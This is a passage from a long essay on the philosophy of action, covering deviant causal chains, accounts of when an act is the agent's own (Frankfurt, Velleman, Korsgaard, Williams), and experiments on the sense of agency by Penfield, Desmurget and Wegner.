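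If a motorised glove did what the superhero does, many people would probably say that the climber had let go. So the difficulty is that the superhero decides whether to help, not that the movement is produced with help. A defender of the sensitivity test can exclude any causal chain that runs through another agent's decisions. This seems reasonable, but the definition of an act would then mention somebody else's acts, and the original aim was to explain acts in terms of simpler things.

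In a related proposal, which Di Nucci discusses, Markus Schlosser says that an intention must cause a movement in virtue of its content, that is, because it is an intention to do this and not something else. The climber's intention causes his hand to open only by making him nervous. Schlosser thinks nervousness has no content, so the content of the intention can't explain why his hand opened.

Torbjörn Tännsjö objected that ordinary acts also have parts of this kind. When he kicks a ball, his desire to kick it causes many small leg movements that are not responses to what he desires. Schlosser could reply that these movements are not intentional under descriptions such as "lifting my leg by 12 centimetres", but that kicking the ball still is. That seems fair, but he would then be conceding that an intentional act may depend on links that do not respond to the content of the intention. He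 would still have to explain why the climber's nervousness is a problem when these other links are not. The natural answer is that the small leg movements work together to get the ball kicked and would be different if the ball were somewhere else, but this answer relies on sensitivity again.

### Following the plan

The gunman is easier to deal with, because he planned to kill his victim with a bullet and the pigs were no part of his plan. David Armstrong proposed an early version of a repair, which Davidson discussed, that requires the chain of events to match, at least roughly, the steps in the agent's practical reasoning. Mele and Moser require that the agent's plan guide her and that what happens not diverge significantly from what her evidence gave her reason to expect.

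Di Nucci thinks the plan has to become absurdly detailed to rule out accidents. Suppose the gunman's plan was to hit the victim in the chest and kill him. The bullet hits the victim in the chest, but he is wearing a bullet-proof vest. The impact knocks him onto a sharp knife, and he dies. This fits the plan, so we must add that the bullet itself was to kill him, and then somebody will think of another accident. Few murderers have plans that exclude all such accidents. Di Nucci also objects that adding these details changes the example, because the original gunman only intended to shoot his victim dead.

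This last complaint is not very persuasive, since somebody who aims a gun at a man usually has some idea of how the man will die. Mele and Moser can also partly answer the first one. They do not need a plan that lists every possible accident, provided that falling on a knife differs significantly from being shot. But their answer then depends heavily on what counts as "significant". If the gunman aims at the heart and hits the head, he has still killed his victim intentionally, and we know this without measuring how far the bullet was from its target.

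Requiring the movement to match the agent's plan hardly helps with the climber. Bishop argued that some movements are too basic for the agent to have planned how to make them, and opening one's hand is a good candidate. Even if the climber did plan to release his little finger first and then the others, his nervousness might happen to open his fingers in that order. Davidson was unsure whether anyone could solve the problem of the pigs, but he thought no one could solve the problem of the climber.

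### The spider and the coasting car

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that causal theories are wrong to distinguish an act from a mere happening by what came before it. He objected that such theories allow that a person might lose all contact with his body at the moment his act begins. *Frankfurt's Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action*, a set of lecture slides, suggests that this is unfair to some of them. An intention to swim the Channel starts the swimmer off and also keeps her swimming, and if she gives it up she will climb into the boat.

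Frankfurt's alternative is guidance, which is control of a movement while it is under way. A movement is purposive if something is in place to correct it when other forces push it off course. It is an act if the agent guides it, even if he never has to make a correction. Frankfurt describes a driver who is coasting downhill and is satisfied with the car's speed and direction. He may never touch the controls, but the car is moving under his guidance because he is ready and able to intervene.

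By this standard Frankfurt's spider also acts when it moves its legs, but not when a boy ties strings to them and pulls them in the same pattern. If spiders don't have reasons, then Davidson was wrong to think that the difference between acts and happenings depends on reasons. The lecture notes *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* ask whether we are sure that spiders have no intentions, and point to research on spider cognition. That is a fair question, but the same point could probably be made with a simpler animal.

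The idea of guidance explains the climber's case convincingly. He could not stop his hand from opening, slow it down, or change his mind halfway, and the nerves that opened it were not set up to correct the movement.

It is harder to explain when guidance belongs to the agent. Carter cites Frankfurt's own example of the pupil of an eye, which dilates when the light fades. Something in the body controls this, but the person doesn't. Frankfurt's account therefore has to distinguish a mechanism guiding a movement from a person guiding it, which is very close to the distinction it was supposed to explain. We can't say that a person guides a movement by doing something to it, because we would then be explaining acts in terms of acts. So Di Nucci, who defends guidance, treats it as a passive form of control.

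Some philosophers hope that psychology can help. Buehler's *Guidance of Visual Attention* uses empirical research to explain what it is for an individual to guide something. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions others who trace deviance to a lack of attention, or to a failure in the fine-grained intentions that control the muscles. These accounts may well explain what went wrong in the climber, but it is less clear that they explain why a process of attention should count as the climber rather than as another mechanism inside him.

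Frankfurt's account may also allow too many people to guide the same event. Suppose a driving instructor with her own set of pedals sits beside the driver of the coasting car. She too is satisfied with its speed and ready to brake, so on Frankfurt's account the car seems to be moving under her guidance as well. In another paper, Di Nucci argues that cases like this bring Frankfurt's account into conflict with his own work from 1969. There Frankfurt described someone who decides on his own to do something while another person stands by, ready to make him do it if he wavers. Frankfurt's point was that the man is responsible for what he does even though he could not have done otherwise. But the person standing by is much like the driver of the coasting car. Di Nucci is willing to accept that two people may guide the same event, and this seems tolerable for the car, since we might well blame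 the instructor if it hit somebody.

Guidance also doesn't explain why someone is acting. If you poison Charles, you guide your hand with the same care whether you want to spare him pain or get rid of him. So Davidson's challenge remains. One way to meet it is to combine guidance with causation. Kieran Setiya says that when someone does something intentionally, his desire to do it causes his behaviour and continues to guide it. "Guide" has to mean more than "sustain", because the climber's desire might keep him nervous the whole time his hand is opening. If it means that the desire would correct the movement when something went wrong, Setiya's view is much like the sensitivity test, and the superhero case is a problem for it too.

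People can also do something intentionally without guiding it all the way through. Davidson's queen, for example, can do nothing more once the poison is in the king's ear. Di Nucci thinks the gunman does not kill his victim intentionally because he can't control the pigs. But if a gunman knew that these pigs always stampede downhill at the sound of a shot, and fired to make them trample a man at the bottom, he would surely have killed the man intentionally, even with no more control over the pigs. For results outside the body, guidance seems to matter less than whether things go as the agent had good reason to expect. The plan repair therefore probably works better for the gunman, while guidance works better for the climber.

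### Leaving it to the climber

Perhaps the repairs fail because they identify the wrong cause. According to one tradition, when someone acts, the cause is the person and not some state or event within him. In the eighteenth century Thomas Reid held that only a being with understanding and will can be a cause in the strict sense, which is close to what al-Ghazali had said about agents. Roderick Chisholm revived the idea in 1964. He used the example of a man whose hand moves a staff, which moves a stone. On his account, the man moves his hand by causing an event in his brain, and no earlier event makes him cause it.

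This view is appealing partly because of the complaint that the agent disappears from the usual causal story. *Agency and Alienation* takes up this complaint. Melden had earlier protested that if desires caused our movements, we would be helpless victims of what goes on in us. Davidson thought this protest came from assuming that every cause needs an agent. He says that some causes have no agent, including a person's own reasons.

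Agent causation gives the right answer about the climber, which is that his nervousness, not he, caused his hand to open. But we already knew that he did not let go, and it is not clear that the theory adds anything. Davidson put this as a dilemma in *Agency*. If a man's causing his hand to move is a further event, we can ask whether that event is his act, which is the same question we began with. If it is not a further event, then saying that he caused the movement just means that it was his act.

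Maria Alvarez and John Hyman avoid part of this dilemma in *Agents and Their Actions* (1998). They deny that agents cause their acts. On their view, a man who opens his hand causes the hand to open. His act is his causing this, and they do not count the causing as an event, so there is no further event to ask about. They also deny that "he caused it" is short for "one event caused another."

This is neater than Chisholm's version, but people cause many things that they do not do on purpose. A man with trembling hands rattles the cup he is holding. In that sense, even the nervous climber may have caused the rope to slip. We would still have to explain what makes some of these effects intentional, and it is hard to see how to do that without mentioning people's reasons.

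Erasmus Mayr (2011) tries to make agent causation less mysterious by arguing that humans cause changes in essentially the same way as other things in nature do. This presumably fits with Ibn Rushd's view that fire really burns things.

### Mary's asparagus

George Wilson and Scott Sehon think that we explain an act by giving its purpose, and that we can't reduce this to giving its cause. If we say that the climber loosened his hold to be rid of the weight, we give the purpose of the loosening, but it had no purpose if his hand opened because he was nervous.

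Non-causalists still have to meet Davidson's challenge. Guido Löhrer and Sehon answer it with the example of Mary, who eats asparagus knowing that it is both healthy and delicious. If she would have eaten it even if it had tasted bad, but not if it had been unhealthy, then she ate it for her health. Van Miltenburg's test for the two gardeners worked in much the same way. Löhrer and Sehon say that these facts about what Mary would have done depend on the purpose of her act, not on causal relations between her mental states and her movements.

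The test works well for Mary, but it would not rule out the climber's case. If he had not wanted to be rid of the other man, he would not have been unnerved, and his hand would have stayed closed. So he too would not have loosened his hold without that reason. A defender of purposes needs to add the condition that the climber would have done something else if that had been necessary to get rid of the weight. This is a good addition, but it is the sensitivity test again, and causal theorists can use it too.

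The test can also go wrong when someone has a backup reason. Suppose Mary is eating the asparagus purely for her health, but would have eaten it for the taste if it had been unhealthy. She would have eaten it either way, so the test does not show why she is eating it now. Causal theorists have less trouble here, because they can say that her concern for her health is causing her to eat it and her liking for the taste is not. But they haven't told us how to find out which reason is the cause, and Davidson did say that you might be wrong about why you poisoned Charles.

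### No simpler parts

Lavin and Anton Ford deny that an act is a movement plus something inward. If they are right, every repair will face new deviant cases, because once we have described a wish and an opening hand separately, nothing we add will turn them into the act of letting go.

The record of the last fifty years gives this view some support, though less than it might seem to. Philosophers have failed to define many things, including knowledge, and a failed definition does not show that the thing has no parts. Defenders of the view also have to say something about the two climbers. Both men wanted the same thing and both hands opened, but only one man let go of the rope. Even if we refuse to analyse this difference, we need to be able to recognise it. And as Paul's example of the two gardeners suggested, theories that use the agent's knowledge in place of a cause may have deviant cases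 of their own.

Davidson agreed that nobody was going to produce the definition, but he still held that reasons are causes. He said he could be certain a rock broke a window, because he saw it happen, without knowing any law about which blows break which windows. In the same way, we can know that a man acted because of what he wanted without being able to define the right way for a want to cause an act.

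The comparison helps him against those who deny that reasons cause anything, but it helps less with the climber. Someone who saw the climber's hand open and knew exactly what he wanted still would not know whether he had let go or had just lost his grip. She might get a better idea by watching whether he grabbed at the rope as it ran out.

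## The man who ends a friendship without deciding to: when an act is the agent's own

The nervous climber can truthfully say that he never chose to let go. In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), David Velleman describes a man who might say much the same about ending a friendship in a quarrel, although his case involves no physical slip.

A man has long looked forward to meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. As they talk, the friend's offhand remarks provoke him. He raises his voice, his replies get sharper, and they part in anger. Thinking it over later, he realises that his grievances had been piling up for weeks. Before the meeting they had already hardened into a resolution to end the friendship over this disagreement, and that resolution made his replies so hurtful.

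So the man's desires caused a decision, and the decision caused him to speak as he did. Velleman, who tells the story in the first person, thinks the man could accept all of this and still deny that he made the decision or carried it out. The man might say that as his words became shriller, it was his resentment speaking, not him.

The man's motives worked in the way motives usually do, as *The Agent's Role in the Causation of Action* stresses in Velleman's defence, so this is not another deviant causal chain. The climber's wish to be rid of the weight opened his hand only by making him nervous. The man's grievances made his remarks hurtful, and hurtful remarks are an effective way to end a friendship.

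### The disappearing agent

Velleman called the usual causal theory "the standard story of action", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy the name has caught on. Velleman objects that the person in this story does nothing. His desire and belief cause an intention, which causes a movement, and he is only the place where this happens. Alfred Mele calls this the problem of the disappearing agent, or the shrinking agent.

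Velleman thinks that someone who acts in the full sense forms an intention in the light of his reasons and moves his body in the light of that intention. He therefore intervenes between his reasons and his intention, and again between his intention and his movements. His reasons and intention can't play this role, because they are among the things he intervenes between.

Chisholm would have concluded that the person is a cause in his own right. Velleman doesn't, because he thinks all explanation is in terms of events and states. He looks instead for a mental event or state that plays the agent's role. He accepts that the standard story is true of many acts, such as those people perform halfheartedly or without realising what they are doing, but he objects that it leaves out what he calls human action "par excellence".

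Michael Smith replied in 2012 that causal theorists had already given the agent a role. On his view, an act requires a desire, a belief about means, and the exercise of the agent's capacity to combine them. In his example, a pianist plays G sharp instead of G because he wants to seem nervous. He plays the wrong note intentionally only if he would have played G had he not wanted to seem nervous, and would have played F had he thought that F would make him seem nervous.

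This is a version of the sensitivity test, and it works well for the pianist. But *The Agent's Role in the Causation of Action* objects that someone can pass it without fully taking part in what he does. This seems to be true of the man who quarrelled. If he had believed that cold politeness would end the friendship more surely than shouting, he would presumably have been coldly polite. Smith's test can exclude the climber, but it doesn't distinguish the quarrel from an act the man decided on openly.

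### The unwilling addict

Velleman's problem grew out of a case in Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). An addict hates his addiction and fights his craving, but always fails to overcome it. He wants to take the drug and also wants not to take it, and he wants the second desire to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. In Frankfurt's view, the addict can sensibly say that the force that makes him take the drug is not his own, and that he takes it against his will.

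Frankfurt compares him with two other addicts. One has the same craving but doesn't care which of his desires moves him, and Frankfurt calls him a "wanton". The other is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew the craving if it faded. Like the unwilling addict, he can't resist the drug, but Frankfurt thinks he takes it of his own free will because he identifies with his desire for it.

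On this account, an act is the agent's own if he wants the desire behind it to move him. This gives a clear answer about the unwilling addict, but the quarrel is harder to classify. At the time, the man did not know he had resolved to end the friendship, so he had no view about whether that resolution should move him. This makes him more like the wanton than the unwilling addict. Later he may be appalled, or he may decide that the friendship had been bad for years and be glad it is over. But it would be strange if being glad later could make him the author of the quarrel.

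Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire, and asked why it should count as what the addict really wants when his craving does not. Suppose he wants to be free of the craving only because his parents taught him to be ashamed of every pleasure, and he wishes he could get rid of the shame too. He then disowns his second-order desire, so we need a third-order desire to settle what he really wants, and there is no obvious place to stop.

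Frankfurt anticipated this regress and said that a person can end it by committing himself decisively to one of his desires, so that no question remains about higher-order desires. But committing oneself is something a person does, and we can ask what makes the commitment his own. Frankfurt later said the person need only be satisfied with his higher-order desire, meaning that he has no wish to change it. Being satisfied is not a further act, so this stops the regress. But a severely depressed man may have no wish to change a desire only because he has no wish to change anything, and this doesn't seem to make the desire his own.

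Watson himself suggested looking at what a person values. The addict craves the drug even though he thinks it would be better not to take it. But Velleman replies that people can be alienated from their values too. For example, someone may notice with dismay that he still judges people by the standards of a school he hated.

### A desire nobody can disown

Velleman concludes that if a person can disown any motive he can step back from and examine, we need a motive he can't step back from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Agency*, his candidate is the desire to act in accordance with reasons. When someone asks which of his motives gives him the best reason to act, this desire leads him to ask. If he then asks whether he has a good reason to go along with the desire itself, he is still acting on it. Velleman also thinks the desire adds its force to whichever motive seems to provide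 the strongest reason, which is what happens when we say a person throws his weight behind one of his motives.

The account fits the quarrel well. The man never considered whether his grievances were a good reason to end the friendship, so his desire to act in accordance with reasons played no part in ending it. The addict concluded that he shouldn't take the drug, but his craving was too strong. In both cases, the behaviour came from something other than the motive that plays the agent's part.

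However, it is not clear whether the desire is to act for some reason or for the best reason. The unwilling addict has some reason to take the drug, since it will relieve his craving, so he could satisfy the first desire by taking it. He can't satisfy the second that way, but it seems possible to lose or disown a desire to act for the best reason. A man who has spent his life weighing pros and cons might be sick of it and long to do something on a whim. Velleman could answer that the man has then found a reason for acting on a whim. This may be true while the man is thinking about it, but if he later acts on a whim without thinking, it would be odd to say that the whim was less his own than his years of weighing things up.

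In his later book *How We Get Along*, Velleman gives self-knowledge a larger role. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, an authentic person in Velleman's sense knowingly portrays himself, while an inauthentic person acts on a false conception of himself. The man at the meeting thought he was settling a disagreement when he was ending a friendship, so his performance was inauthentic. But the addict may know perfectly well that he is an addict and that he is about to do what addicts do. If self-knowledge were all that mattered, taking the drug would be fully his own act, even though he hates the desire that makes him do it.

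### Policies and principles

Michael Bratman, who thinks of intentions as plans, agrees with Velleman that the standard story doesn't explain how people govern themselves. But he doesn't think we need to find an attitude that nobody can disown. He appeals to what he calls self-governing policies, which are policies about which desires to treat as reasons when we deliberate. According to *Agency*, he thinks these policies can speak for a person because they help hold the person's life together over time, even though the person can reconsider and revise them.

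The unwilling addict might have a policy of treating his craving as a symptom and never as a reason, and the man at the meeting might have a policy of not holding grudges against his friends. This would explain why we should identify him with his wish to make peace. He had kept up the friendship for years and had looked forward to the meeting, whereas his resolution to end the friendship was at most a few weeks old.

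Suppose instead that he had always put up with his friend's rudeness because he learned as a boy never to make a fuss, and that the quarrel was their first honest conversation in years. His policy of keeping quiet has given his life coherence, but he may feel that it was never really his. Bratman could require that he be satisfied with his policy, but then the case of the depressed man is a problem again.

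Christine Korsgaard argues more ambitiously in *Self-Constitution* (2009) that a person acts only when the whole of him does, and not when one of his impulses prevails. She compares a person to a city. If a Spartan attacks an Athenian, it does not follow that Sparta is at war with Athens, because Sparta acts only when its citizens act under its constitution. Her argument belongs to a recent style that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes, which begins with the idea that practical reasoning is figuring out what to do and then derives the forms of such reasoning from what it is to act.

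Korsgaard gives the example of deciding to spend the day working on her book. A moment later she will want to stop, and timidity, idleness and depression will each give her impulses to do something else. If she always acted on the latest impulse, there would be no difference between her and the series of impulses. She has to make herself into a single agent by holding to a principle, and she argues, following Kant, that she must be able to will that principle as a universal law.

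On this view, the man who quarrelled is like Sparta when a few hotheads attack an Athenian on their own initiative. He had come to make peace, but part of him started a quarrel. The unwilling addict is more like a city in a permanent civil war that the wrong side always wins.

But Korsgaard's account seems to excuse wicked people. A swindler who robs a widow after years of planning is not acting on a principle he could will as a universal law. If only such principles can make an act his own, then the robbery was not his act, and it is hard to see whom we should blame.

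Korsgaard replies that acts can be defective and still be acts, just as a house with a leaking roof is still a house. She thinks wicked people govern themselves, but by principles that unify them less well. This allows us to blame the swindler, but it isn't a convincing description of him. He seems wicked without being badly organised, and he may be far more single-minded than an honest man who loses his temper with his friends.

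Her reply also weakens her verdict on the quarrel. If a defective act is still the agent's own, the man who quarrelled could be the author of what he said, even though he was divided when he said it.

### Whether anyone was missing

According to *Agency*, Mele argues that no desire could be the agent, because agents deliberate, decide and act, while desires do none of these things. The agent is the human being who acts. Someone who doesn't identify with his motive still takes part in what he does, although in a defective way. The causal theory explains what it is to act intentionally. It was never meant to explain what it is to act wholeheartedly or autonomously, so Mele thinks its failure to do so is no objection to it.

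An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action similarly separates involuntary or unconscious behaviour, purposeful activity like that of Frankfurt's spider, intentional action, and the autonomous acts of self-conscious agents. Mele thinks Velleman criticised a theory of intentional action for not being a theory of autonomy.

If the man rang his friend and explained that it was only his resentment speaking, the friend could fairly point out that the resentment was the man's own. Jennifer Hornsby argues more generally in *Agency and Alienation* that people who regret the influence of a desire or an emotion, or even feel alienated from it, are still the ones who have it. She contrasts them with people who have anarchic hand syndrome, a rare condition caused by brain injury in which a hand moves against its owner's will. Those movements have no psychological explanation,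 so it makes more sense to blame stray forces in the brain.

Hornsby agrees with Mele that an agent is a human being who acts, but she doesn't accept his defence of the causal theory. She finds it odd that Velleman thinks the theory is true of people who are depressed, tired or out of control, and false only of those whose agency is in good order. Ordinary acts also count against this division. A woman who puts on her coat, leaves the office and buys an evening paper before catching her bus has not deliberated much or expressed any deep values, but nothing she does is defective.

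Hornsby thinks the theory goes wrong much earlier, when it treats an act as one more event in a stream that we can describe without mentioning people. If we can't find an agent in that stream, adding another mental state won't help, even a desire to act in accordance with reasons. She says a person raises her arm intentionally if she tries to raise it and, in trying, exercises her capacity to raise it at will, so that her arm rises because she tries. She admits this is circular, since it mentions the capacity to raise an arm.

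The climber matters more than the quarrel in deciding whether to accept the circularity. Mele's reply seems right about the quarrel. The man answered his friend sharply on purpose, so by Davidson's criterion the quarrel was his act.

The causal theory still has a problem, but a narrower one than Velleman suggests. If we had interrupted the man and asked why he was ending the friendship, he would have said sincerely that he wasn't aware he was. For Anscombe, this would show that he did not end it intentionally. The causal theory seems to imply that he did, since his resolution caused his behaviour in the normal way. We could deny that something he didn't know about was really a resolution, or accept that people sometimes carry out intentions without knowing it. In either case, we need not say that he was absent from the conversation.

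### The lorry driver

A person can also be unable to disown something he never wanted. In "Moral Luck" (1976), Bernard Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams says the driver will feel differently from any spectator, even one sitting next to him in the cab. Anyone can regret that the child died, but only the driver can regret having killed the child, a feeling Williams calls agent-regret. The driver may want to do something for the parents even though he knows nothing could make up for the death, and he may not feel any better if his insurance company pays them.

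People will try to console the driver by telling him it wasn't his fault, and they will be right. But Williams observes that we would have some doubts about a driver who accepted this too readily. The driver can know that he did nothing wrong and still be horrified that he killed a child. So his horror doesn't show, as someone might object, that he is confusing causing a death with being guilty of it, or that he would feel no worse than his passenger if he thought clearly. Williams thought that only an insane conception of rationality would forbid such feelings.

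None of the four accounts of authorship explains why the death is the driver's own. He had no desire of any order to kill the child and saw no reason to, and killing the child expressed no policy or principle of his. A natural conclusion is that the death is his just because he caused it.

But other people caused it too. Suppose the child's father had sent him across the road to buy bread. The father will probably never forgive himself, and he may well feel agent-regret, which Williams thinks can extend to almost anything we cause through something we did intentionally. Yet the father did not kill his son. After he sent him out, the boy stepped into the road and the driver hit him.

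Or suppose that a gust of wind, like the one in Aristotle's example, throws a man against the child and knocks the child under the lorry. The man's body helped to cause the death, and he may be as upset as the driver. But he can truthfully say that he didn't do anything, while the driver can't, because he was driving the lorry.

So causation alone isn't enough. The death is the driver's own because he caused it by doing something on purpose, namely driving, much as the naval officer sank the *Bismarck* by pressing a button to call for tea. But he must actually have caused it. If the police wrongly tell a driver that his lorry hit the child, he will feel the same horror until he learns that it was another lorry. (People can even be mistaken about whether they moved their own hand.)

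If the resentment, and not the man, had ended the friendship, he would be like the passenger in the cab, sorry that two old friends had fallen out but with no reason to apologise. But he probably does want to apologise, and he has more to answer for than the driver. His friend can ask what he had against him, which the parents could not sensibly ask the driver about their child, and now that the man has thought it over, he can answer.

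## The hand moved by an electrode: experiments on the feeling of having acted

From the 1930s on, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield operated in Montreal on people whose epilepsy did not respond to drugs. He gave them only a local anaesthetic, so they were awake while he touched the exposed surface of the brain with an electrode to find where their seizures began. When he touched the motor strip, which controls movement, a limb on the other side of the body moved. W. W. Norton's *Stimulation of the Conscious Human Brain* notes that these movements surprised the patients. Penfield wrote in 1975 that when he asked patients about a hand he had just moved, they answered that he had done it, not they.

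The patients were right, because like Aristotle's man in the wind, they contributed nothing to the movement. But they could feel the hand moving and knew it was theirs, so feeling one's hand move must differ from feeling that one is moving it. Psychologists call the second of these the sense of agency, the feeling or judgement that one is producing a movement or its effect.

Penfield's electrode could produce movements, tingling, and music so vivid that one patient accused him of turning on a radio, but it never made anyone will or decide to do anything. By 1975 he took this as a reason to think that the mind is separate from the brain. The argument was weak, because an electrode that affects a great many cells at once may be too crude to produce a decision. Later surgeons also came closer to producing one than he had.

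### Seven patients

In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009) electrically stimulated the brains of seven awake patients during surgery. According to The Psychologist, they stimulated the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, in three patients and the premotor cortex, just in front of the motor strip, in the other four.

A weak current in the right parietal cortex made patients want to move the left hand, arm or foot. In the left parietal cortex, it made them want to move their lips and talk. The patients used words like "will" and "desire" unprompted, Yong reports in *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* (2009). A 76-year-old man quoted in Discover said he had not moved but had felt a desire to roll his tongue in his mouth.

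With a stronger current, the parietal patients believed they had moved, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity. One of them said, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?"

The premotor patients made the opposite mistake. Their mouths and limbs moved, but they firmly denied it. One man bent his wrist, fingers and elbow and rotated his forearm. When the surgeons asked whether he had felt anything, he said no.

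There were only seven patients, all with brain tumours, which can cause the surrounding tissue to reorganise. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* raises this concern about one parietal patient, whose tumour was near the electrode. Its experiment applied magnetic pulses through the skull to a parietal area in healthy people and produced no sensation of movement, although the pulses were shorter than the electrical stimulation and mostly in a different place.

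It is also unclear whether these patients had the experience Penfield failed to produce. Someone can want to lick his lips without deciding to, and the patients who received the weaker current wanted to move but lay still. In 1991 Itzhak Fried had stimulated another region, the supplementary motor area, and produced urges that felt irrepressible, then movements when he raised the current. But an irrepressible urge is not a decision either. *Free will debates* adds that nobody tested whether Desmurget's patients could distinguish an intention produced by the current from one of their own. So Penfield may still be right that no electrode has made anybody decide something. But if a current can produce a desire, there is less reason to expect decisions to come from outside the brain.

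### Predicting a sensation

The most common explanation of the sense of agency is the comparator model, which *Modulation of Motor Awareness* attributes to Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and her colleagues. It has four steps:

1. The motor system sends a command to the muscles.
2. A copy of the command goes to another system, which predicts what the movement will feel like.
3. The limb moves, and sensations come back from it.
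4. A comparator, which gives the model its name, works out the difference between the predicted sensation and the actual one.

The person feels that she made the movement if the difference is small, and that something else was involved if it is large. This also explains why it is hard to tickle yourself, since you predict the touch of your own fingers and so feel it less.

Suppose a woman reaches 20 centimetres for a cup. She predicts a movement of 20 centimetres and feels one of 20.5, a difference too small to notice. If somebody bumps her elbow and her hand travels 26 centimetres, the extra 6 feel like a push. The table applies the same invented distances to the patients.

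| Case | Predicted movement (cm) | Actual movement (cm) | Difference (actual minus predicted) | What the person reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for a cup | 20 | 20.5 | 0.5 | "I moved" |
| Reaching, with a bumped elbow | 20 | 26 | 6 | "Something pushed me" |
| Penfield's patient | 0 | 20 | 20 | "You did that" |
| Parietal patient, strong current | 20 | 0 | −20 | "I moved" |
| Premotor patient | 0 | 20 | 20 | "Nothing happened" |

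The model works well for the first three cases but not for the last two. The parietal patient predicts a movement and gets none, so according to the model he should notice that something is badly wrong. Instead he is sure that he moved. Defenders of the model can reply that we become aware of moving through the prediction, before any comparison. Some independent evidence supports this: when Patrick Haggard and Elena Magno delayed people's hand movements with a magnetic pulse, the time at which people thought they had moved hardly changed. On this version of the model, the prediction gives a person the impression that she moved, and the comparison affects only whether she thinks anything else helped or hindered her.

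The premotor patient is harder to explain because his numbers are the same as those of Penfield's patient, who noticed the movement at once and disowned it. Perhaps the current in the premotor cortex both moved the limb and disrupted the comparison. *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness* (2020) supports this. Awake patients performed a task with one hand and reported aloud on how it was going. Current in either the premotor cortex or an area that receives sensations from the body stopped the hand, but only the patients who received the premotor current failed to notice that their hand had stopped.

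### Delusions of control and the anarchic hand

Some people with schizophrenia believe that somebody else is moving their limbs. One explanation, the comparator model, is that their motor commands are normal but their predictions are not. If a man reaches 20 centimetres for a cup but predicts a movement of only 5, his prediction doesn't account for the other 15, and he may feel as if something carried his arm.

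Wegner and Wheatley, in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), describe evidence for this from Christopher Frith and John Done. People with schizophrenia played a video game in which they had to correct their own errors without seeing the results of their movements, which should be possible for someone who can predict where a movement is going. Those who had experiences of alien control were worse at it than those who did not.

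But a faulty prediction explains only why the man's arm feels pushed, not why he believes that a neighbour or a machine is pushing it. Most people whose arm felt odd would see a doctor. Schizophrenia can also involve thoughts that seem to come from someone else. A thought doesn't move a limb or send back a sensation, so it isn't obvious what the comparator would compare. Ralph Hoffman proposed that such thoughts seem alien because they don't fit what the person is trying to think about. In Wegner and Wheatley's example, someone is talking about the weather when the thought "Eat the wax fruit" comes into his head.

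The anarchic hand, which Wegner and Wheatley call the alien hand, is another difficult case. They quote a 1989 report of a woman whose left hand groped for nearby objects, picked at her clothes, and grasped her throat while she slept. She slept with the arm tied down. She never denied that the hand was hers, but she spoke of it as if it acted on its own.

Picking at clothes takes fairly precise control, so her motor system was presumably predicting what the hand would do. If the predictions were accurate, the comparator model implies that she should have felt she was moving it. The hand probably felt alien because its movements did not match anything she wanted, even if they matched the commands that produced them. She didn't conclude that somebody else was controlling the hand, as a person with a delusion of control might have. So the sense of agency seems to depend partly on how people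 interpret what happens to them, and not only on the difference between predicted and actual sensations.

### The swan on the screen

Wegner and Wheatley think the feeling of having acted comes mainly from interpretation. They ask us to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day and thinking that a certain branch is about to move, just before it does. If this happened again and again, we would start to feel that we were moving the branch. We would not feel this if the branch moved before we thought of it, if something other than the branch moved, or if we saw a lumberjack shaking the tree. The thought, they say, has to come just before the event (priority), match it (consistency), and be its only apparent cause (exclusivity). They think we come to feel that we move our own limbs in the same way.

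In their "I Spy" experiment, 51 students each shared a computer mouse with a partner who was secretly working for the experimenters. The two rested their fingers on a small board on top of the mouse and slowly moved a cursor around a picture of about 50 toys. Every half minute or so, music in the student's headphones signalled when to stop. After each stop, the student marked a point on a line from "I allowed the stop to happen" (0) to "I intended to make the stop" (100).

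The student also heard words, supposedly as a distraction. On four trials, the partner had instructions to stop the cursor on a particular toy, such as a swan, and the student heard "swan" 30 seconds, 5 seconds, or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. On the other trials, the partner let the student choose where to stop.

On average, students rated the forced stops at 52 and the free ones at 56. They rated the forced stops higher when they heard the word 5 seconds or 1 second beforehand than when they heard it much earlier or afterward. Wegner and Wheatley conclude that people can feel they intended something that another person did, if they thought of it just before it happened.

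The evidence is weaker than the experiment's fame suggests. The partner could not always force the stop, so the researchers discarded many trials. That left between 27 and 40 usable ratings for each timing, and only eight students had usable ratings for all four timings. The result was statistically significant, but not by much. The remaining trials may also overrepresent those in which the student happened to be moving the right way already. Wegner and Wheatley found that students did not drift towards the named toys when they were free to stop anywhere. But a student who has just been looking for the swan might still give way more easily when somebody pulls the cursor towards it.

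The ratings are also hard to interpret. A student who marks the middle of the line may mean that he and the other person made the stop together, which was true as far as he could tell, since both had their hands on the board. Students also rated even their free stops at only 56, so a rating of 52 doesn't show a firm conviction of having made the stop.

Later support seems to have come mainly from variants of the experiment. Wegner, Betsy Sparrow and Lea Winerman published one in 2004, in which a person stood with her arms at her sides while somebody behind her reached forward through the sleeves of her smock. She felt some control over the other person's arms, especially when she heard each movement announced in advance.

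The opposite mistake is easier to produce. Wegner and Valerie Fuller told students to sense another person's tiny finger movements and press "yes" or "no" keys on her behalf. The students heard easy questions and thought that she heard them too, but she heard nothing. They answered correctly 87 per cent of the time and credited her with 37 per cent of the influence on the answers. Similarly, people who expect a weight on a chain to swing make it swing, even when they are trying to hold it still. *Voluntary and involuntary motor behaviours in the varieties of religious experience* notes that they do not experience these small movements as voluntary acts.

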